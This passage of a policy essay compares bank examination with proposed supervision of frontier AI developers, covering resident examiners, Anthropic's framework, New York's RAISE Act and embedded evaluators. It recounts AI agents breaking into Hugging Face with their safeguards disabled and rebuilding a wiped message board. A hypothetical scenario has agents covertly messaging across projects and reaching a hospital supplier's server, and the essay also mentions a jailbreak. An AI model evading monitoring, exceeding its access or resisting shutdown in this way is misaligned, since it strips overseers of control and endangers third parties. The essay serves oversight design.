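Bank examiners already assess AI without using any ratios. The OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks about their AI governance and "kill switches" during routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework which suggests that a bank can classify each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much the bank lets the system decide, and how closely people oversee it (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). These questions would also suit an AI developer, though a frontier model that helps build its successor is much harder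 to judge than a bank's fraud detector.

US bank regulators have also been limiting examiners' discretion, notably through the 2026 rule that ties most matters requiring attention to a risk of material financial harm. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such limits because of AI-related risks. Under a similar test for AI, an examiner whose only evidence was a few unexplained messages might be unable to act.

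The burden of proof matters a great deal when nobody can measure the danger. The law could place that burden on the developer by requiring it to explain a serious warning before its agents regain their permissions. The examiner would then not have to prove that the agents were dangerous, but developers would lose time to false alarms.

### 5. Intervention can come in time

Regulators can close a failing bank on a Friday, and insured depositors usually have their money by Monday. Nobody can reliably shut down a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because an order to the developer does not delete copies that others may have made. Mehta adds that central banks can lend to the whole financial system in a crisis, but governments have no comparable tool for containing a misaligned model that is spreading.

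Large banks rarely get an orderly closure, so the contrast is less sharp. Tarullo notes that in the 2007–09 crisis the US government generally saved them by arranging takeovers or providing aid. Strong powers also don't ensure early action. The Swiss bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a supervisor has to use its powers as well as hold them.

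Before release, a developer can still contain its model. In the hypothetical case, it could cut the agents' internet access, cancel their permissions or stop them. Anthropic kept this kind of control over Claude Mythos Preview. Notice & Comment reports that the company worked with the federal government to give the model only to a small group of vetted companies, for defensive use. This control makes internal use the best time for a supervisor to act, provided no copy has escaped.

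The supervisor also has to understand the warning in time. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. When the company wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. If people inside the company took two months to understand the activity, outside examiners could easily take as long.

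The ordinary procedure for issuing an order to a bank would be too slow, because the hypothetical agents could run for at least another two months before the order took effect. A temporary order would suit the case much better because it takes effect immediately. But its legal grounds, such as likely insolvency or harm to depositors, don't apply to AI models, so Congress would have to write new ones.

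Acting early also costs money. According to Columbia SIPA's slides, early intervention at weak banks reduces the FDIC's losses but tightens credit. Suppose stopping the invented agents for two weeks would cost the developer $100 million, and a serious escape would do $10 billion of damage. If the pause would prevent the escape, it is worth ordering when the chance of an escape is above 1 per cent. But nobody can tell whether that chance is 5 per cent or one in a million, so the lack of a way to measure safety also makes it harder to act in time.

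One answer is to decide some cases in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Juneja and Sane would likewise set fixed limits for irreversible harms. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor halt any action on a short, published list, which includes the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain them). The hypothetical agent that reached the hospital supplier's server would probably trigger such a stop at once. The messages between projects might not, because everything stayed inside the company. The fifth premise therefore holds best for dangers that someone has anticipated.

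### 6. The firms are few and within reach of the law

The number of frontier developers is small enough for close supervision, but some of them are abroad and some publish their models' weights. A national supervisor's reach depends on both:

| Developer | During internal use | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, keeps its weights | Examiners can enter and order a pause | The supervisor can order the company to withdraw the model |
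| Domestic, publishes its weights | Examiners can enter and order a pause | Copies remain in circulation |
| Foreign, sells access in the country | The supervisor needs the company's consent or help from the company's home government | The supervisor can ban sales |
| Foreign, publishes its weights | The supervisor needs the company's consent or help from the company's home government | The law can reach domestic users but not most copies |

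Control over access to a large market gives a government some influence abroad. A foreign bank needs permission to open a branch in the United States, and Congress could similarly make supervision a condition of selling frontier AI there. Oxford Martin AIGI's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that British law must cover foreign developers and that a well-designed domestic law can also influence conduct elsewhere by example.

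Koonin is more doubtful. He accepts that governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders, but thinks that controlling the development of more capable models faces structural obstacles because the work is global. The table supports part of his objection. If the invented developer were in a country that refused to cooperate, American examiners would have no right to see the March warning. They would probably learn of the problem from the hospital supplier, if the supplier noticed the intrusion.

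Open weights cause a different problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once a developer has published them, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. Before publication, an open-weight developer is as easy to examine as any other. If the invented company planned to publish its weights in September, its examiners would have about six months to find a reason to stop the release and no useful remedy afterwards, so they would need to be stricter before release than with a company that could still withdraw its model.

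Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions agree on common banking standards through the Basel Committee, and each national supervisor applies them at home. Mehta thinks that unanimous agreement is unrealistic for AI, but that an agreement between the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction would discourage companies from moving to escape the rules. A country that wanted to lead in AI might still see more to gain by staying out of the agreement.

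A national supervisor could protect the hospital supplier from the domestic developer regardless of what foreign companies did. But it could not limit the danger from AI as a whole if a foreign developer without similar controls was close behind. The sixth premise is strong for domestic developers, weaker for foreign ones that want access to the market, and mostly false for foreign developers that publish their weights.

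### Nuclear inspectors as a rival comparison

People who picture government officials working inside AI companies often think of nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, and federal rules require the plants to give them offices and immediate access. A nuclear accident is also more like an AI disaster than a bank failure is, because money can't undo the harm from either.

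The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a kind of numerical measure of risk that AI lacks. Engineers can estimate core damage frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core, and the NRC can rank many inspection findings by how much they raise that chance. An increase of less than one in a million per year gets the lowest rank, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 gets the highest. Unlike AI models, reactors also change slowly, stay in one place and can't be copied. Banks change faster than reactors and their examiners rely more on judgement, so bank supervision is the closer comparison for everyday oversight of AI developers.

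Nuclear law is a better precedent than bank supervision for irreversible steps. A company needs a licence before it starts a reactor, whereas bank examiners normally let managers act and then review what they did. An AI supervisor could review most internal work afterwards, as bank examiners do, but require permission before a developer publishes a powerful model's weights. For example, if a warning from March was still unexplained when a developer sought approval in September, the supervisor would have a good reason to refuse.

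## Proposals and laws for a public AI supervisor

Peter Wills and Chris Hughes want public examiners who can order an AI company to change course. Anthropic has proposed a more limited agency that would rely at first on private evaluators. New York has already created an office inside the department that supervises the state's banks, but the office will mainly receive reports.

### Wills's plan to make supervision a condition of training

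Wills would first ban developers from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervised developers would file regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. They would also learn about abilities that a developer had discovered in a model but not announced.

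At first, supervisors would mostly pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills's full paper, as quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, also includes a power to "undo" a deployment.

Wills suggests that supervisors could also decide the order in which users get a new model, so that institutions responsible for public safety have time to prepare. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws might go to electricity companies a month before anyone else, so they can repair the flaws in their systems.

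Wills doubts that governments will match AI companies' salaries. He hopes to attract people who want to serve the public and make important decisions. His summary of the plan doesn't specify who would pay them.

### Hughes's resident examiners and secret drills

Hughes would create a new agency, perhaps called the AI Supervision Office, to turn Congress's requirements into binding rules. It would place a team of technically trained examiners in each frontier company from the earliest stages of model design. Hughes wants Congress to begin with model safety alone. He thinks lawmakers failed to regulate social media because they lost focus among so many problems, from teenagers' mental health to privacy and misinformation.

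Hughes proposes rotating lead examiners after three years, instead of the five the OCC allows, because AI changes so fast. The supervisor would then lose each examiner's experience with a company sooner.

Hughes also proposes stress tests. Examiners would present a company with an emergency, such as an AI system taking control of a power grid or a payment network, and the staff would have to show that they could override the system or shut it down. The company would not see the scenario in advance.

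Suppose the invented developer has 4,000 copies of its model running when examiners start a drill by announcing that some have entered a payment network. Staff stop 3,900 copies within ten minutes. The other 100 run in an outside cloud account, and the only employee who can close it is on holiday. If the company had known the scenario, it could have checked that account the week before. The drill would still not show whether a model would resist a real shutdown.

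The Federal Reserve publishes its stress test scenarios, although Hughes says it keeps them secret so that banks can't rehearse. The case for secrecy is stronger in AI, where the drill tests whether people can cope with a surprise, than in banking, where the stress test mainly tests a balance sheet that the bank can't transform overnight.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, endorsed the bank comparison the same week in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper American Banker.

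### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes three months before he cited bank supervision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the models should have to pass technical tests, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is a detailed proposal aimed mainly at the US government. It would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It focuses on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

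At least every six months, each developer would publish a report on these risks, covering the models the developer sells and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish any disagreement. The framework suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluator's job.

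The framework offers several options for enforcement. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under one option, the agency could act only in four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
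- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Under one option, the agency could not act solely on its own opinion that a model was dangerous. Under another, it would have to sue the developer rather than penalise it directly, though it might be able to impose temporary measures in an emergency. Either limit would make it much weaker than a bank supervisor, which can act on its own examiners' findings.

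Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls Anthropic's answer sharply different. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) says Anthropic's plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

### What AI examiners would inspect

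Bank examiners rely heavily on the reports that a bank's own managers use. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that supervisors should likewise see whatever evidence an AI company's safety team relies on, or ought to rely on.

Suppose a company says its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Examiners would want the test results, but they might also need a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The ordinary version might refuse to answer even if it were capable of helping. If a result looked surprisingly good, the examiners could repeat the test. They might look at the training data if they suspected tampering, but they would seldom need the training algorithms, which are valuable trade secrets.

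Examiners would also read logs of models' actions and, where available, the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. The company would first remove customers' identities from both. A live feed from the company's internal monitors could alert examiners to unusual activity between meetings.

A supervisor would need to pay particular attention to how developers use their own models internally. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers sometimes give these models fewer safeguards than their public ones. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had switched off safeguards that would normally block dangerous cyber activity. An examiner could have asked beforehand who had checked that the agents couldn't reach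 the internet.

Anthropic's framework would require regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in and reach the model's weights, the developer's technical secrets and its training computers. The tests would cover attacks by dishonest employees as well as outside hackers. The developer would tell the agency what kinds of weakness the tests had found and whether it had fixed them.

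### Mehta's early warnings and safety buffers

Examiners assigned to one company may not notice a danger that is developing at several. After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators adopted more measures aimed at the financial system as a whole. One is the counter-cyclical buffer, extra capital that regulators can require banks to hold when lending grows unusually fast and allow them to draw on when conditions worsen. Mehta adapts these ideas to the models that AI developers use internally.

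The first part of Mehta's proposal is a warning system. Developers, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. A government coordinator would send each report to a group of specialists with a response planned in advance. For example, the same trick for getting round safeguards might work at one company on Monday and at another on Wednesday. Neither company may know about the other's case, but the coordinator would see both reports and could warn a third company.

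The second part would tighten controls when risk increased. Models that did badly on Mehta's three measures would need more independent testing and might lose access to some tools or networks. Controls would also tighten across the industry when a "Capability Surge Index" showed that leading models were advancing unusually fast. For example, the coordinator might raise the required testing period from two weeks to four during a surge and lower it afterwards. Mehta thinks rules that relax in quieter periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

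The largest developers would also have to plan how to shut down a dangerous model, much as large banks write "living wills" that explain how to wind them up safely.

These controls can't absorb losses as a bank's capital does, so "buffers" is a loose name for them. Two extra weeks of testing, for example, help only if the testers find the problem. The proposed index also depends partly on Mehta's uncertain damage scores.

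The warning system looks more practical because it could start without agreed scores. Mehta proposes that two parts of the US Commerce Department run a voluntary trial: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Neither can currently compel developers to report incidents.

### New York's office for frontier AI

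The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It makes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York-chartered banks, responsible for overseeing frontier developers. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who previously headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

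The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if a company develops, deploys or operates them at least partly in New York. Most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

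All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an immediate risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes the office mainly as a recipient of reports. The Act's reporting provisions do not let the office's staff enter a company, read its logs or question its employees.

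A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without registering and paying its share of the office's costs. Registration only requires basic information, such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the rule is less demanding than Wills's ban on unsupervised training. The office began accepting registrations on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

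According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" category.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and $3 million for each later one. A company's failure to follow its own safety framework counts as a violation, which makes some of its promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

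Fees from large developers will cover the office's direct and indirect costs. The law requires "pro rata shares", but its fee provision doesn't specify whether to base them on revenue, computing power or something else.

### The designs compared

| | Wills | Hughes | Anthropic | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Developers above a computing threshold; figure not stated | Frontier developers; threshold not stated | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue |
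| **Information** | Reports, documents, interviews and meetings | Resident teams, documents, meetings and drills | Risk reports, outside evaluations and security records | Published frameworks, confidential summaries and incident reports |
| **Powers** | Advise; delay, change or reverse a release; revoke a licence | Write rules and order corrections | Fine developers, block releases and restrict models, perhaps only through a court | Fine developers, mostly through a court |
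| **Staffing** | Technical experts in government; number not stated | Resident examiners; leaders rotate after three years; number not stated | Private evaluators at first; agency staff not stated | State employees; number not stated |
| **Funding** | Not stated | Not stated | Government or pooled money for evaluators; agency funding not stated | Fees from large developers |
| **Control of the supervisor** | Not stated | Not stated | Court review; leadership not stated | Office reports to the state's superintendent of financial services |

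In the invented warning from March, agents passed messages between separate projects and one connected to a hospital supplier's server. The designs would lead to quite different responses. Under New York's law, the connection alone would probably not count as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. The messages might count if the agents had deceived the company to get round its monitoring and this had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. But the research managers think the warning is a false alarm, so they might not report it. The office could first hear of it in a quarterly summary, and the law's main penalties are fines, which would not stop the agents.

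Anthropic's framework defines this kind of incident similarly but gives the company 15 days to report it. Under the framework's most restrictive option, the agency could then act only after a listed violation. Hughes's resident examiners could learn of the warning the same day and order the company to fix its monitoring. Wills's supervisors could do much the same if they had a live feed or regular contact with the safety team.

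New York's law covers more ordinary failures, such as a company ignoring its published framework, but Anthropic's proposal is stricter on model theft. It would require a developer to report any unauthorised copying of its weights, whereas New York's specific provision on stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or injury.

### Protection of incumbents

Strict rules can protect the companies that already dominate an industry if newcomers can't afford to comply. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own position. Mehta makes a similar point about supervision generally and suggests lighter duties for small developers, grants for academic and non-profit ones, and free software to help companies comply.

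The revenue thresholds in Anthropic's plan and New York's law exempt most start-ups, but a company just above the threshold could still struggle to pay for supervision. A flat fee of $20 million, the earlier high estimate for a team of 20 examiners, would take 4 per cent of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue. A fee based on revenue would avoid that.

Examiners' habits are harder to correct. Some bank examiners treat the most common practice as the right one, and AI examiners may similarly expect smaller developers to copy the largest. The supervisor could reduce this risk by asking companies to show that their methods work, without prescribing which methods to use. That would require better ways to measure safety than anyone has now.

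### Leaks through examiners' access

Wills acknowledges that giving examiners access to a developer's secrets creates a security risk. A leak could help a competitor catch up or let a criminal exploit a flaw before the developer fixes it.

Mehta would keep model weights, customers' data and commercial secrets out of the reports sent to government. New York's law exempts internal-use and incident reports from public records requests and requires the office to limit who sees the internal-use reports. The office may share both kinds with other government bodies. Narayan suggests that states could exchange them securely over a platform financial regulators already use. Sharing would help other states spot a common problem, but it would also let more people see the reports.

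*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* sees little general need for examiners to work on site but makes an exception for close study of a model's internal workings, partly for security. The most sensitive material could then stay at the company, with examiners taking away only their conclusions.

New York takes less risk by collecting summaries, but its office will see much less. If a company's summary leaves out a weakness, the office cannot use the reporting provisions to check the original logs.

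### Spreading scope

A supervisor that starts with the risks of biological weapons and runaway models might later take on copyright, political bias or job losses. Wills warns that this would burden companies and distract examiners from the worst dangers. The long checklists Tarullo describes at the bank agencies suggest this fear is realistic.

Hughes would have the supervisor start with model safety, and Anthropic's framework lists four dangers. Both limits on scope would help, although Anthropic expects its list to change. New York's office must publish an annual report starting in 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, so lawmakers rather than examiners would decide whether to expand its main duties.

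Mehta would have the supervisor's powers expire on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. That would force lawmakers to review how the agency had changed. It would also give developers a regular chance to lobby for its abolition, much as a yearly budget vote does.

A narrow list of subjects is also risky, because supervisors are most useful when they notice something that nobody listed. The law could let examiners investigate any serious threat to life or critical services but require the legislature's approval before they permanently supervise subjects outside the list.

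### Arbitrary discretion

The federal government already has considerable power over AI companies, even without a dedicated supervisor. By late June 2026, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), a federal directive had led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers worldwide. The government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

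Mehta worries that a government could use safety powers to punish developers it disliked, spy on their work or force them to build secret access into their models. Amodei likewise wants safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standard and would let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court.

In the Fable 5 dispute, a rule of equal treatment would have required the government to test comparable models from other companies for similar jailbreaks. If those models failed too, the government would have had to restrict all of them or drop its demand. Anthropic and the administration later discussed a common method for judging jailbreaks, which could have the same effect.

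Wills accepts that supervisors may abuse their discretion but thinks it is worth having, because it lets them respond gently to small problems and gives companies a reason to cooperate. The proposal to confine an agency to listed violations would prevent some abuse but remove much of that flexibility. Equal treatment and fast appeals would preserve more of it, though neither would do much to prevent secret leniency towards a favoured company.

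### The Trump administration and Congress

The Trump administration's stated policy is to keep AI regulation light. In December 2025 the president issued an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Spangler reports that Trump has called the worst-case scenarios a "hoax" and warned that too much regulation would help China. In September 2026 a White House official said that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and that the strictest states should not set national policy.

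But the administration has also become more involved in testing models. In 2026 Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models and to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity problems. The order was formally voluntary, but Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) judges that it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. The order and the directive to Anthropic suggest that the White House objects less to government power over AI than to permanent rules on how the government uses that power.

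Members of Congress from both parties have put forward bills. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that includes rules for frontier AI. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Another bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act, would make the largest developers hire federally certified evaluators. Hughes objects that the bill would not create a public supervisor or place government examiners inside companies.

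Congress could also weaken New York's office, because a federal law can override a state law, which an executive order can't do. Anthropic's framework opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the framework's own strongest proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already do, have become law. If Congress follows the same pattern, it might replace New York's reporting duties with something no stronger.

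New York is preparing to enforce its law in the meantime. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit and began hiring for it.

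## Outside evaluators inside AI companies compared with bank examiners

While governments debate public supervision, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting private organisations study their safety practices from the inside. These outside evaluators have no government authority and are there at the company's invitation. The two companies have offered them quite different terms.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

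On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Nolan reports that Amodei also promised the evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, and he wants evaluators because a promise to do so means little if nobody can confirm it. He called on governments to require the same access at other frontier developers.

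The work began with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic gives them equipment and a workspace but can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

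Anthropic is letting outsiders in because it can't publish all the evidence about its own safety. Some of it would help criminals, and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to look at the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into.

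The October terms' protection against a veto was new. METR had earlier agreed to review another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely or cut any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic cut nothing and that METR kept all its conclusions, but METR still needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

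### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on the same day as Amodei. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's task as finding out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The agreement lets Apollo publicly describe the limits it worked under.

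Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the nonprofit research lab's access. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the reasoning these models write out before they answer. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

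Researchers quickly pointed out the gap between the pilots and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with safety concerns might well keep quiet on those terms. Bank examiners compare several people's answers, which the evaluators will find hard to do if the company picks the people.

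OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should welcome the pilots because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but should also be clear that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

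### The terms side by side

The closest match to a bank examiner is the METR team at Anthropic. Transluce's pilot shows how much narrower the terms can be.

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects them** | The supervisor | Anthropic chose the organisation | OpenAI chose the organisation and must approve each person |
| **Who pays** | The supervisor, from fees on banks or its own income | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies computing, equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace |
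| **What they see** | Almost any record, by legal right | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | A few models and selected tests, transcripts and documents |
| **How long they stay** | Years, with rotation | Ongoing | Six weeks |
| **What they publish** | Very little about an individual bank | Their conclusions and some evidence | A report on released models only |
| **Who may redact** | The supervisor decides what to release | Anthropic, for some sensitive information | OpenAI may request redactions |
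| **Whether they can stop anything** | The supervisor can issue orders | No | No, but they can complain to a board committee |

A bank can't pick its examiners, though it can sometimes pick its supervisor by changing its charter, as Countrywide did. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks, but the same power would let a company turn away an evaluator who had embarrassed it before.

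METR's first long stay at Anthropic was also small by the standards of bank supervision. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to late October, and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, which a New York Fed team of 22 would do in little more than a week. But the Fed team has to cover a whole bank, while METR was studying only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

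METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might eventually notice that one company's practice is much weaker than the other's, as bank examiners do in a horizontal examination. How much it can use that knowledge depends on what information each company lets it take outside the company.

### Publication and its limits

Outside evaluators inform the public better than bank examiners do. Examiners' findings about a bank mostly stay secret, whereas METR published its conclusion about Anthropic a week after leaving the company.

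METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests. Scores on that index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny suggests this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

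But readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than they know about a bank examination. But they have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

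METR was free to disagree with Anthropic and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted the company's view that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for this danger. If examiners had a similar disagreement with a bank's managers, the public would probably never hear of it.

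OpenAI's terms remove much of this advantage because they bar Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Inside access is most useful for these models, since nobody outside the company can test them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will at least see them.

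Publishing findings is also less risky for an AI developer than for a bank, because a developer has no depositors who might panic and withdraw their money, and evaluators can withhold the details of a weakness until the company has fixed it.

### Hill's objection

Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor who studies banking, told CNBC in September 2026 that evaluators with access but no power resemble an internal compliance department. Compliance staff check whether the company follows its rules and warn managers when it doesn't, but the managers may carry on anyway.

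The example of the invented developer, whose agents connected to a hospital supplier's server in March, supports her objection. An evaluator with METR's access could find the warning, read the logs and tell the company's leaders that the safety team was right. If the research managers still refused to stop the agents, the evaluator could publish the disagreement, but only after the company had a chance to ask for redactions. By then the agents might have been running for weeks. A bank supervisor facing a similar emergency could issue a temporary order that took effect immediately.

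Defenders answer that publicity can put pressure on companies, because customers, employees and legislators can react to what evaluators publish. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic raised concern in the field and led some people to call for new regulation of AI that builds its own successors. A compliance department can't create that kind of public pressure, so Hill's comparison fits Transluce's work on internal-only models, which it may report only to the company and its board, better than it fits METR's work at Anthropic. But publicity works only if other people care enough to act, and it would be a poor way to stop an agent that was already inside a hospital supplier's computers.

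Defenders also argue that voluntary access builds expertise that a later law could use. The early assessments provide some evidence for this. When staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues add that there was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Problems like these give a legislature that wants to create examiners a better idea of what to guarantee them.

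Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole comparison with banking. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that offering METR as a check looks suspiciously like an attempt to avoid real oversight. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, since Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other developers. Gyges is right about revocation, though, since a bank must keep admitting its examiners even if it dislikes them.

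### A fuller design for embedded assessments

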